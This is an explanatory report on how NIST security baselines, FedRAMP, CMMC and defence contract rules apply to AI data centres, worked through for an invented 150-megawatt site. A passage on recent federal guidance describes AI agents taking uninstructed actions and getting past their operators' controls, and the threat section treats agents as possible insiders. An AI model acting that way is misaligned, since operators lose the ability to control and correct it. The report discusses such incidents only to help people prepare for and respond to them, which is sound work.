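# Applying Federal Security Control Baselines to AI Data Centres

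## Federal security controls and the buildings that house AI compute

Federal security control baselines are lists of safeguards that US government agencies start from when protecting a computer system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes three security baselines (Low, Moderate and High), all drawn from one catalogue, Special Publication (SP) 800-53. NIST calls each safeguard a control. One covers guards and locks at the door, another covers who may change a server's settings, and there are hundreds more.

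Companies train and run large AI models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips called accelerators. The baselines can be mandatory in data centres that handle work for federal agencies. Other operators may adopt them voluntarily, as NIST encourages private organisations to do. NIST's control catalogue is general enough to cover any system that processes, stores or transmits information, including supercomputers. However, much of the difficulty in applying it to AI data centres arises because NIST did not write it with buildings full of accelerators in mind.

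The running example here is an invented site, a leased building that draws 150 megawatts and holds 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, eight to a server. Its only tenant is an AI developer that does some of its work for federal agencies. The developer's most valuable possession there is a model with 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers also called weights. At one byte each, the weights take up 2 terabytes and fit on a single solid-state drive.

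### From the statute to the baselines

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which updated a 2002 law, makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information in proportion to the harm its loss would cause. Each agency must run a security programme and undergo an independent evaluation every year. The duty also covers agency information held outside the agency's own buildings. NIST defines a federal information system as one used or operated by an agency, its contractor or another organisation acting on the agency's behalf. The controls are mandatory for these systems. National security systems, which do intelligence, military or classified work, fall outside these FISMA requirements and follow a separate instruction, CNSSI 1253.

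FISMA does not list safeguards. Congress left that to NIST, and an agency works through four NIST documents to get from the statute to a list.

It begins with Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, issued in 2004, under which the agency rates the harm that would follow if it lost the confidentiality, the integrity or the availability of its information. A limited adverse effect rates Low, a serious one Moderate, and a severe or catastrophic one High. The result is a set of three ratings:

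security category = {(confidentiality, *c*), (integrity, *i*), (availability, *a*)}

FIPS 200, issued in 2006, turns the three ratings into one. The system's impact level is the highest of them:

impact level = max(*c*, *i*, *a*)

A system rated High for confidentiality and Moderate for integrity and availability is therefore a High system. If the developer at the example site holds agency data whose disclosure would be catastrophic, the starting list of controls includes High controls for backup power as well as for confidentiality. FIPS 200 also sets very general minimum requirements in 17 areas and directs agencies to meet them with controls from SP 800-53.

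SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls sorted into 20 families, each with a two-letter label such as PE for Physical and Environmental Protection. Seventeen families match the areas in FIPS 200. The other three cover programme management, the handling of personal information and supply chain risk. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, contains the baselines, which list the controls that a Low, Moderate or High system starts with. Because the catalogue is separate from the baselines, a private developer can take controls from it without going through the federal rating process.

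Choosing a baseline is an early step in the Risk Management Framework. In NIST's (2016) order, an organisation prepares, categorises the system, selects controls, implements them and assesses whether they work. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the system to operate, and monitoring continues while the system runs.

The current edition of the catalogue is Revision 5, Release 5.2.0, of 27 August 2025. The catalogue's web page, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), still listed it as the latest release in November 2026. NIST wrote the update in response to an executive order on cybersecurity, and NIST (2025) says it is meant to make software updates and patches more secure and reliable. *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a notice page that NIST keeps up to date, lists one new control, SA-24,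 and two new enhancements, SA-15(13) and SI-2(7). NIST did not change the tables in SP 800-53B, so the new items belong to no baseline and an organisation that wants them must add them itself.

### One control in full: PE-3

Every control in the catalogue has the same layout. It begins with a statement of what the organisation must do, with blanks to fill in, followed by a discussion that explains the statement without adding requirements. Cross-references to related controls come next, then any enhancements, which are numbered additions that strengthen the control. The numbering has gaps where NIST has withdrawn an item. For instance, the entry for CM-5(2) only refers to CM-3(7).

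PE-3, physical access control, is a good example because anyone who has visited an office building has encountered it. The right-hand column below fills in the control's blanks, which NIST calls parameters, with invented values for the example site.

| Part of PE-3 | What the organisation must do | Parameter | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Verify each person's authorisation before entry, and control movement in and out | Which entry and exit points; guards, devices or both | Lobby and loading dock; badge readers and guards |
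| b | Keep logs of physical access | Which points | Lobby and loading dock |
| c | Control access to areas open to the public | Which controls | Camera and locked inner door at reception |
| d | Escort visitors and control their activity | In which circumstances | Every visit beyond reception |
| e | Secure keys, combinations and other access devices | None | None |
| f | Take an inventory of access devices | Which devices; how often | Badges and metal keys; every quarter |
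| g | Change keys and combinations at intervals, and after a loss, a compromise or a holder's departure | How often | Every year |

How strict PE-3 is depends largely on its parameters. An operator who changed the locks every ten years would satisfy the wording of part g, provided that no key went missing and no keyholder left. Two buildings can therefore both comply with PE-3 but differ considerably in how hard they are to enter. Some programmes close this gap by setting the parameters for everyone. FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for agencies, does so for many controls.

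STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a commercial copy of the catalogue that marks the baselines beside each entry, lists PE-3 in the Low, Moderate and High baselines, but its first enhancement, PE-3(1), only in High. PE-3(1) requires a check on access to the system itself, in addition to the check at the building's entrance. Its discussion refers to areas with "a concentration of system components", which at an AI facility are the data halls.

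Under the Moderate baseline, the developer could pass PE-3 with a guarded front door and no control at the door to the accelerators. It could choose to control that door too, since the discussion of the basic control, as STIGViewer reproduces it, allows access points to include interior ones. The High baseline requires this interior control.

### What is inside a large AI facility

A control such as PE-3 must apply to a particular object, such as a door, server or network. NIST's most detailed description of the objects in an AI data centre is the draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published on 27 July 2026. It adapts NIST's existing layout for high-performance computing, the kind of supercomputing that national laboratories use for simulations, and divides the facility into four zones by function.

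The computing zone contains the servers and their accelerators. Here the developer prepares training data, trains models and runs them for users (inference). Very fast links connect the accelerators within a rack, and a second high-speed network connects the racks, so that thousands of chips can work on one training job. The weights are the most valuable asset, and a copy must be in the accelerators' memory, in the busiest part of the building, whenever a model is being trained or run.

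The data storage zone holds training data and models on several tiers of storage, and the faster tiers cost more. Raw text, video and audio usually go into object storage, which keeps each item as a unit with its own label instead of arranging files in folders. This zone also exchanges data with systems outside the facility.

Users, administrators and outside data enter through the access zone. It checks identities and hosts an AI gateway, a server that receives requests for the model and routes them to machines that can process them. Data transfer nodes move large datasets in and out. Guo and Tomlinson give this zone much heavier duties than the access zone of a scientific supercomputer, because an AI service may take requests from the public all day. They add that some designs may place a gateway in the computing zone, so the zones are defined more by function than by physical location.

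The management zone configures and monitors everything else. It schedules jobs, manages accounts, collects logs and connects to the baseboard management controllers (BMCs). A BMC is a small processor on a server's main board that can restart the machine or replace its firmware, even when the operating system is not running. The example site has at least 12,500 BMCs, one in each server, and someone who gained control of the management zone could reach them all.

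The draft's scope is narrower than its title suggests. Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment, which they also call the "AI data center". They leave the site perimeter, the building, the operational technology (OT) that runs power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative. The exclusion is not complete, since their list of threats includes tampered hardware and disloyal insiders. Still, PE-3 as worked through above falls almost entirely within the excluded areas. The four zones therefore do not cover the loading dock, the chillers or the landlord's guards at the example site.

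The draft does not cover OT, facility construction, power, supply chain, or physical and personnel security, but NIST has put these subjects on the agenda of a workshop scheduled for 22 and 23 July 2026. The workshop announcement is titled *Securing AI Data Center*.

### What there is to protect, and from whom

Protecting the model weights comes first because their theft cannot be undone. Whoever copies them can run the model elsewhere without the developer's knowledge. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, lists training data and proprietary algorithms alongside the weights as targets for theft.

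Checkpoints, the snapshots of a model saved partway through training, need separate attention. They let engineers resume after a fault without starting again. Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failures at this scale that occur daily and sometimes hourly, and a single failed server can halt a run of several weeks. Engineers therefore save checkpoints often. Each one is also a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, so frequent saving creates more copies to guard.

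An attacker can also disrupt a training run without stealing anything, by poisoning the data, altering a checkpoint or stopping the cooling. Under FIPS 199, theft of the weights is a loss of confidentiality, a poisoned run is a loss of integrity and a halted run is a loss of availability. The same building can suffer all three, and controls against one may do little about another; encrypting storage, for example, does not protect the cooling system.

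The Foundation for American Innovation focuses on attacks by capable nation states and sophisticated insiders, and expects the threat to grow as models become more capable. Guo and Tomlinson also name state-sponsored groups, along with industrial spies. They count AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, as possible insiders because an agent may hold access rights inside the facility much as an employee does. Neither document estimates how likely any of these attacks is, so an operator can use them to begin choosing controls but not to rank those controls.

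### Three scales that sound alike

People who discuss the security of AI facilities use three sets of levels, often in the same conversation. The sets measure different things.

| Scale | What it ranks | Who uses it | The levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, Moderate, High | Harm if a system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability | Federal agencies and those who run systems for them | Limited, serious, and severe or catastrophic harm |
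| IL2 to IL6 | Sensitivity of the information that a cloud service may hold | The Defense Department and its cloud suppliers | IL2: public and other low-sensitivity information; IL4: controlled unclassified information; IL5: more sensitive unclassified information, including that of national security systems; IL6: information classified up to Secret |
| SL1 to SL5 | The attacker that the defences should withstand | AI developers and policy researchers, by choice | SL1: amateurs; SL2: professionals looking for easy targets; SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders; SL4: ordinary operations by leading state-level hackers; SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable states |

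The first scale comes from FIPS 199. The second is the Defense Department's, in which "IL" stands for impact level. NIST uses the same phrase for Low, Moderate and High, which explains much of the confusion. The Defense Department's scale no longer has an IL1 or an IL3 because the department merged them into the levels above. The third scale comes from a 2024 report on securing model weights by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation.

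No formula converts one scale into another, and IL5 and SL5 are unrelated despite sharing a number. A High rating is based on how bad a loss would be, regardless of who might cause it. A hospital system can rate High because patients would die if it failed, even if no foreign intelligence service has any interest in it. RAND's levels are based on the attacker. They also focus on theft of model weights, so a facility could reach SL5 and still lose a month of training to a power failure.

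At the example site, all three could apply at once. The agency work would have a FIPS 199 rating. If the developer sold a cloud service to the Defense Department, that service would need an IL. The developer's own model might have neither, because no federal rule rates a private company's weights merely for being valuable, though the developer could still choose to build for SL4. A claim that the site meets High would therefore apply to only one system in the building, which may not be the one a spy would target.

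### The missing standard

In July 2026 Guo and Tomlinson concluded that established standards, guidelines and best practices specific to AI data centre security are lacking. Their own draft, which they present as groundwork for such guidelines, analyses threats and offers basic recommendations but contains no baseline that an assessor could apply to a building. The Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same view in February after surveying commonly used standards, including SP 800-53. It found that many of their controls were still sound and even foundational, but were not designed for AI training. It suggested starting from the High baseline and documenting where the controls need adapting, a method that NIST calls an overlay.

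The draft may matter before NIST finishes it. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein describes the draft as voluntary for private companies but notes that federal contracts have included earlier NIST publications, among them SP 800-53. The history it cites is real, but the firm had reason to stress the stakes because it advises clients on such matters and was urging them to comment. NIST took comments on Guo and Tomlinson's draft until 25 September.

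NIST has since issued guidance on a related subject with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and get past their operators' controls. "Super intelligence" here means what most people call AI; ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the wording to a recent executive order that told agencies to change the term. Some of the advice applies to the same assets. For example, the agencies single out the copying of model weights as a channel to restrict, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. But they wrote the guidance for teams that train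 and test agents, and the ten practices do not amount to a security standard for the building, its power supply or its 12,500 servers.

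## Establishing which federal requirements apply to a facility

Federal security requirements attach to information, usually the government's, and bind a company through a legal instrument such as a contract, an authorisation or a lease. No federal baseline applies to a building simply because it is full of accelerators. An operator therefore needs to ask, for each system, whose information it processes and under what instrument. At the example site, the developer might run a public chatbot, a service for a civilian agency and a defence project in the same hall, with different rules for each.

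### A procedure for finding the triggers

The table below starts with national security work because the civilian rules don't apply to systems used for it. An operator should answer the remaining questions even after answering yes to one, since several instruments can cover the same company and sometimes the same system.

| Question about the system | If yes, what applies | What creates the duty |
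|---|---|---|
| Does it hold classified information, or do intelligence or military work for the government? | CNSSI 1253 for the system; 32 CFR Part 117 for a contractor with access to classified information | National security policy; a classified contract |
| Does an agency run it, or does someone run it on the agency's behalf? | FISMA, and through it FIPS 199, FIPS 200 and the SP 800-53 baselines | Statute for the agency; contract for the operator |
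| Do agencies use it as a cloud service? | FedRAMP | The agency's terms of purchase |
| Does the Defense Department use it as a cloud service? | A departmental authorisation at the right IL | A defence contract |
| Does a contractor keep controlled unclassified information on it for the contractor's own work? | SP 800-171, plus CMMC for defence work | A contract clause |
| Does a contractor keep other non-public information about a federal contract on it? | The 15 basic safeguards in FAR 52.204-21 | A contract clause |
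| Does it stand on federal land, or depend on a federal licence with security terms? | Whatever the terms require | The lease or licence |
| None of these | No federal control baseline | |

A developer that trains a model on pages from an agency's public website owes the agency no protection for those pages, even though the government produced them, because it has signed no agreement with the agency. A developer with no federal contract of its own may still have duties as a subcontractor, because many of these clauses require contractors to include them in their subcontracts. The building's owner is usually not a party to the developer's contract, so the lease has to cover whatever the developer needs from the owner's guards or engineers.

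### Systems run for an agency

Which requirements apply depends largely on whether the developer is running a system on an agency's behalf. If an agency hires the developer to operate the agency's benefits-claims system on 40 servers at the example site, that is a federal system. The agency must rate it, choose a baseline and authorise it, and the contract will require the developer to carry out the controls. If the agency instead hires the developer to write a report and sends it sensitive files for that purpose, the developer keeps the files on its own systems for its own work. SP 800-171, a shorter list of requirements for contractors, then normally applies in place of the FISMA baselines.

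Most AI developers are more likely to encounter the baselines by selling a cloud service to federal agencies. FedRAMP exists so that agencies do not each have to assess the same service from scratch. Providers take part because agencies generally need the certification before they can use a service. The certification covers the service, but not every system in the building that houses it.

FedRAMP is changing quickly, and older guides to it are now misleading. Its established route, Rev5, is named after the current edition of SP 800-53. Providers using Rev5 had to prepare packages of hundreds or thousands of pages, hire an independent assessor and find a sponsoring agency, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). Under the newer route, FedRAMP 20x, providers show how their existing practices meet a set of "key security indicators" and do not need a sponsor.

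The programme's 2026 rules also replace the Low, Moderate and High labels with certification classes, which FedRAMP (2026) set out in July along with opening dates.

| Class | Closest older designation | 20x route |
|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready, a preliminary status | Opening date 3 August 2026 |
| B | Low | Opening date 31 August 2026 |
| C | Moderate | Opening date 31 August 2026 |
| D | High | Pilot planned for late 2026, formal option for early 2027 |

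A provider can enter at Class A with a SOC 2 Type II report, a common commercial audit, but must begin moving to Class B or higher within 12 months of having a federal customer. Class C has only recently come into use. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reported on 3 November that Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to complete the full process.

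On FedRAMP's published schedule, a developer that needed High in November 2026 could not yet apply for it through 20x in the ordinary way. It could use Rev5, which FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* (2026) says will stay available until 11 June 2027, although the new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January. Rev5 still generally requires a sponsor, but FedRAMP planned two temporary exceptions from August, for providers that had lost a sponsor and for those converting from the old Ready status. If Class D were delayed by more than a few months, newcomers could have no route to High unless FedRAMP moved the June date. FedRAMP tested 20x at the Moderate level with three providers and then twelve more before opening it generally, and an operator planning a High service should expect a similar trial period.

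20x also affects how much a buyer can learn from a certificate. Providers no longer map their practices to a long list of SP 800-53 controls, so a buyer may have to ask for evidence that the data hall has its own access check, as PE-3(1) requires.

### Defence clouds and classified work

A cloud provider selling to the Defense Department needs the department's own authorisation, at an impact level (IL) that matches the sensitivity of the information. The Defense Information Systems Agency issues a provisional authorisation for the service, and the military organisation that wants to use it then makes its own authorisation decision. For IL4 and IL5, the department adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's, so a provider with a FedRAMP certificate has a good start but still needs the department's authorisation.

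When the Department of Defense (DoD) runs an AI system itself, it uses its own version of the Risk Management Framework under DoDI 8510.01. DoD (2025) is a guide to tailoring that process for AI. It is for people managing the department's systems and does not create a baseline for commercial data centres.

IL6 covers information classified up to Secret, which makes the service a national security system. The statutory definition also covers systems that hold nothing classified if they involve intelligence activities, command and control of military forces, or equipment that forms part of a weapon, or if they are critical to military or intelligence missions, though not routine payroll or logistics. CNSSI 1253, the instruction for all these systems, uses the same SP 800-53 catalogue but keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate instead of using the highest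 of the three.

A contractor that needs access to classified information also comes under 32 CFR Part 117, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual. The rule applies to the company as well as its computers. The government must find the company eligible, which is usually called granting a facility clearance, and it examines the company's ownership for foreign control. Key managers need personal clearances. An agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for a genuine piece of work, as the company cannot apply on its own.

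A developer cannot opt into this regime by declaring its weights secret. Officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. The exception is certain nuclear information, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts no matter who produces it. Officials therefore normally cannot classify model weights that a company trains with its own money and data, however damaging their theft might be.

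### Sensitive information in contractors' hands

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to protect, such as some technical drawings of military equipment. Defence contracts cover CUI in DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the defence supplement to the federal purchasing rules. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026), a contractor holding CUI must generally meet the applicable requirements in SP 800-171 Revision 2. It must also report cyber incidents, preserve images of affected systems and pass the clause to certain subcontractors. NIST derived the 110 requirements in Revision 2 mainly from the Moderate baseline, keeping those that protect confidentiality, so they do little to prevent a training run from being halted.

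The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the department's programme for checking that contractors have put in place the security measures they agreed to. Level 1 covers ordinary contract information, Level 2 covers CUI, and Level 3 covers CUI that needs stronger protection. The department began with self-assessments and planned, from 10 November 2026, to require outside assessments for many Level 2 contracts.

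In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), a notice dated 13 July, officials at the Department of War (a name the Defense Department now also uses) suspended the second phase of CMMC and all later milestones. They cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and ordered a 60-day study. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. The pause was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified about it to a House subcommittee. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* also reports that contracting officers were told in a 3 September memo to remove third-party assessments from contracts.

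National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) reports that the DFARS clause and the basic safeguards in FAR 52.204-21 remain in effect despite the suspension, and that programme managers may still require self-assessments. The government can also conduct its own assessments.

A false self-assessment can be expensive. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, two related aerospace contractors it had accused of claiming payment while knowing that they had not met their contracts' security requirements. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government did not allege any specific breach. The settlement proved none of the allegations, but it shows that prosecutors will pursue contractors whose paperwork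 does not match the systems it describes.

One of the allegations was about storing documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the equivalent of the FedRAMP Moderate baseline. The same duty can make FedRAMP matter to a developer that has no federal customers. If an aerospace firm wants its engineers to paste covered drawings into the developer's chatbot, the firm must ensure that the chatbot's provider meets that standard, and will presumably ask for proof.

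### The developer working for itself

A private developer that trains its own model, on its own or licensed data and for its own use, is normally under none of these programmes, because it runs no agency system, holds no federal information and is bound by no relevant contract clause. This holds whether it uses eight accelerators or 100,000, and however dangerous the model would be if misused. Other laws still apply, including trade secret law and export controls, but neither of these lists security controls the developer must implement at a domestic site.

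The voluntary draft by Guo and Tomlinson does not change that position. The developer may choose to adopt the High baseline, or promise to do so in a contract with an investor or customer. The other party to the contract could enforce that promise like any other contract term, but a federal agency could not.

### Attempts to extend the standards

Since January 2025, the federal government has tried several times to attach security requirements to AI facilities. Each attempt relied on developers wanting something from the government, whether land, chips abroad or defence contracts.

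Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, attached security requirements to the use of federal land. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three federal sites for private AI data centres. Companies would pay for construction, and their agreements were to include standards for cyber, physical and supply chain security. A company leasing a site would therefore have had to protect its models even if they did no work for the government. President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, which is mainly about speeding up permits but still offers federal land to data centre developers.

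The diffusion rule came closest to using a FedRAMP baseline directly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in January 2025 to control worldwide exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most capable closed models. According to *The Framework for AI Diffusion*, a summary by the security assessment firm Coalfire, the rule was aimed particularly at validated end users, which are companies that the bureau approves in advance to receive controlled goods. In exchange for approval, these companies were to accept security conditions at their data centres, with FedRAMP High as a benchmark. A cloud company could therefore have faced federal High controls at a site abroad even if it had no federal agencies as customers.

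The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule, so exporters should check the regulations in force when they ship, but facility plans should not be based on the rule's FedRAMP High condition.

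The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The call appears under a heading about facilities for military and intelligence use, which are meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. That level of protection is close to RAND's SL5 and well beyond what a High rating implies. The plan is a policy statement and does not bind companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* treats NIST's draft SP 800-239 as a response to the call. If it is, a request about government facilities has led to a document addressed to operators in general.

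Congress chose to act through defence contracts. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, has two relevant sections. Section 1512 requires the defence department to write a security policy for all the AI systems it uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts, data poisoning and unauthorised access among the risks the policy must address. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the department has 180 days to write the policy, which makes the deadline 16 June 2026, and a report on threats and security measures is due by 31 August.

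Section 1513 matters more to the operator of a data centre. It requires the department to develop a framework of "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices" for AI technologies, according to the statutory text quoted by the law firm Freshfields. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an alert from another law firm, explains that the department must then write the framework into DFARS and CMMC. The framework would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, so it would cover a data centre that hosts a model somebody else built. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* adds that the department must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements.

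The section directly binds the department. A contractor has duties under it only when a clause based on the framework appears in its contract. When that will happen is hard to predict because CMMC, one of the two mechanisms Congress chose, is suspended. Congress can also amend either section in its annual authorisation act, so an operator bidding for defence work should check the most recent act as well as the solicitation.

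Federal land is still available, but its security terms now depend mainly on the individual lease. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant and the Savannah River Site. Section 1531 of the fiscal 2026 act also addresses data centres at military installations, but according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, it concerns energy and usage.

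### Four cases

The first case is the example site without its agency work. The developer uses all 100,000 accelerators to train its own model and sells nothing to the government. The answer to every question in the table is no, so no federal control baseline applies. The developer, its insurers and its customers decide how the weights are protected. If the developer later wins an unrelated federal contract, such as one for staff training, that contract may require the basic safeguards on office systems that hold information about it. The safeguards would not apply to the training cluster.

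Next, the developer sells a civilian agency access to the finished model through a commercial API, which lets the agency's software send requests and receive answers. The agency is using a cloud service, so FedRAMP applies, at a class that suits the agency's information. If the agency buys through the General Services Administration (GSA), clause 552.239-7001 may also apply. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes the clause, which takes effect on 19 October 2026 and applies when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A contractor that uses a language model only in its own back office is exempt.

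The GSA clause requires the developer to report incidents that may affect government data. Its FedRAMP incident reports can satisfy this requirement if they contain substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives them at the same time. The clause also covers subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the AI, to the extent that they handle government data. It would probably cover a separate company that runs the inference servers, but probably not an owner who supplies only the building and its power. Neither FedRAMP nor the GSA clause automatically covers the cluster where the developer trained the model, even though a copy of the same weights may still be there.

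A Secret workload changes the requirements much more. If a military command runs the model on Secret intelligence reports, the system becomes a national security system under CNSSI 1253. If the developer offers it as a cloud service, the service needs authorisation at IL6, and the developer's access to the reports brings the company under 32 CFR Part 117. A sponsor must put the company forward, and investigators will look at its foreign investors. Staff who can reach the data need clearances. The machines need an approved area, though Secret information does not in itself require a SCIF. These requirements apply to the Secret system and the people and rooms that support it. The public chatbot elsewhere in the building stays under its existing rules, which is a good reason to keep the two systems well apart.

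In the fourth case, the building is on an Energy Department site, and the developer again trains only its own model. Federal ownership of the land does not make the training run an agency system, because the developer is processing its own information for its own purposes, so the lease alone does not trigger FISMA's baselines. The lease can still require any of them, including the full High baseline, and the department may control who enters through the outer gate. Before designing anything, the developer should find out which security standard the lease names and who pays if it changes, and settle whether federal officials may inspect the data halls. If the developer then does classified work for the department, the contract for that work adds further duties.

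### Whether a baseline should be mandatory

The first of these cases is the disputed one. A facility holding one of the world's most capable models may have no federal security obligations, while a five-person machine shop with a few military drawings must meet 110 federal security requirements.

The argument for a mandate is that developers do not bear the full loss when their weights are stolen. A developer loses revenue and some of its lead, but if a hostile state then uses the model to attack hospitals or power grids, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the developer's security budget. Competition also discourages security, since a developer that slows a training run to tighten access may lose ground to one that does not. A mandate would apply to both developers. The government already imposes security rules on private companies in industries where a failure would hurt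 outsiders. Nuclear power plants must protect their digital systems as a condition of their licences, and operators of the main electricity grid must meet cyber standards.

There is some support for binding rules, though mostly for narrower ones. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes section 1513, which is limited to defence work. Freshfields observes that companies that prepared early for previous defence security rules gained a competitive advantage. That may persuade a firm that wants defence contracts, but it gives a purely commercial developer little reason to act.

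Opponents cite the cost of compliance regimes, and CMMC is their best recent evidence. The head of one five-person company told Congress in November that preparing for a Level 2 assessment, paying the assessor and fixing any faults would cost just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk. He wanted the government to keep the standard but define more carefully which information needs it. His figure is a poor guide to the effect on frontier facilities. If accelerators cost $20,000 each, those at the example site cost $2 billion, and a compliance bill a hundred times larger than his would add 1 per cent. Delay is a more serious problem for such a developer than fees, because federal authorisations have taken a long time and the hardware loses value quickly.

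The objection that the High baseline is a poor fit is harder to answer. NIST did not design it to stop a determined foreign intelligence service from copying a 2-terabyte file. A law that made it compulsory might lead developers to have their best security engineers document controls that do little to protect model weights, and it could falsely reassure boards and regulators. Supporters can reply that an overlay could add the missing controls, as the Foundation for American Innovation suggested, but no official overlay for AI data centres exists yet. A mandate today would therefore have to adopt the baseline more or less as it stands.

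FISMA gives NIST no power over private systems, so Congress would have to define which facilities a new law covers. A threshold based on building size would miss training runs shared by several data centres, which NIST's draft already treats as a source of risk. Congress would also have to decide whether to bind the owner, the tenant or both. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that NIST describes security in shared facilities as a joint responsibility of operators, tenants and model owners but puts more emphasis on the operators. At the example site, where the landlord provides the guards and the developer holds the model weights, a rule that bound only one of them would leave the other free to undermine it.

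Current policy leans against a general mandate. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, which reads as an opinion piece, describes Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 as rejecting the idea that security requires a licensing regime for AI development. It presents the order and the CMMC suspension as parts of one effort to cut bureaucracy while keeping real security requirements. The order does not rule out a mandatory security baseline, which need not involve a licence, but it makes early action by this administration unlikely.

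Requiring the High baseline at every private frontier site would be premature, mainly because it was not designed for the attackers in question. Conditions in federal leases and defence contracts are a more workable starting point because the government can set them without a new regulator and revise them as NIST's guidance improves. These conditions would not cover developers that want neither federal land nor federal business, and covering them would require a new statute.

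## Setting the impact level and drawing the system boundary

An operator that uses a federal baseline, whether by requirement or by choice, must make two decisions before looking up controls. It must rate the harm that would follow if someone stole or altered the system's information or cut off access to it, and it must decide which equipment belongs to the system. The rating determines which baseline applies, and the boundary determines which doors, servers and networks the baseline covers and what an assessor will later examine.

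Suppose the developer at the example site trains its own model there and also runs the finished model for a benefits agency, whose staff paste claimants' records into prompts. The agency has to rate its own information. The developer chooses to rate its model by the same method because it trains and runs the model on the same cluster. The ratings below are invented, and another team could defend different ones.

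### Rating the information

The method comes from the first volume of NIST's two-volume guide SP 800-60 (2008) and has four steps. First, the people responsible for the organisation's work and its information list every type of information the system takes in, stores, processes or outputs. Second, the system's security officer gives each type a provisional rating, usually starting from the suggestions in the second volume (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008). Third, senior security staff and the information's owners review those ratings against how the organisation actually uses the information, and record the reason for any change. Fourth, they combine the ratings into one for the system. At an AI developer, researchers need to take part from the start, because a security officer may not know what a half-finished checkpoint is worth.

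The ratings follow FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). Besides Low, Moderate and High, it allows "not applicable" for the confidentiality of information that is already public. In its examples, a Moderate loss might cause significant financial loss, or harm people without endangering their lives. A High loss might stop the organisation from performing one of its main functions, cause major financial loss or kill someone.

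In FIPS 199 notation, where SC stands for security category, the developer rates its weights as follows:

SC model weights = {(confidentiality, High), (integrity, Moderate), (availability, Low)}

The table gives the same three ratings for each type of information at the site.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | High | Moderate | Low | Nobody can take back a stolen copy. A tampered model could mislead agency staff, but they check its answers. Other copies exist. |
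| Checkpoints | High | Moderate | Moderate | A late checkpoint is nearly the finished model. Losing all of them would waste weeks of training. |
| Training data | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Much of it is expensive licensed text. Poisoned data could damage the model, though tests would catch some of it. The developer can obtain most of it again. |
| Agency prompts | Moderate | Moderate | Low | They contain claimants' records. An altered record could delay a payment. Staff can manage without the model for a few days. |
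| Building control data | Low | Moderate | Moderate | False temperature readings could stop the cluster for days, but the servers would shut down before the heat ruined them. |

The claimants' records are controlled unclassified information (CUI), which sets a minimum confidentiality impact level for the prompts. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft of a new edition of SP 800-60, quotes the federal CUI programme's advice that CUI needs at least Moderate confidentiality.

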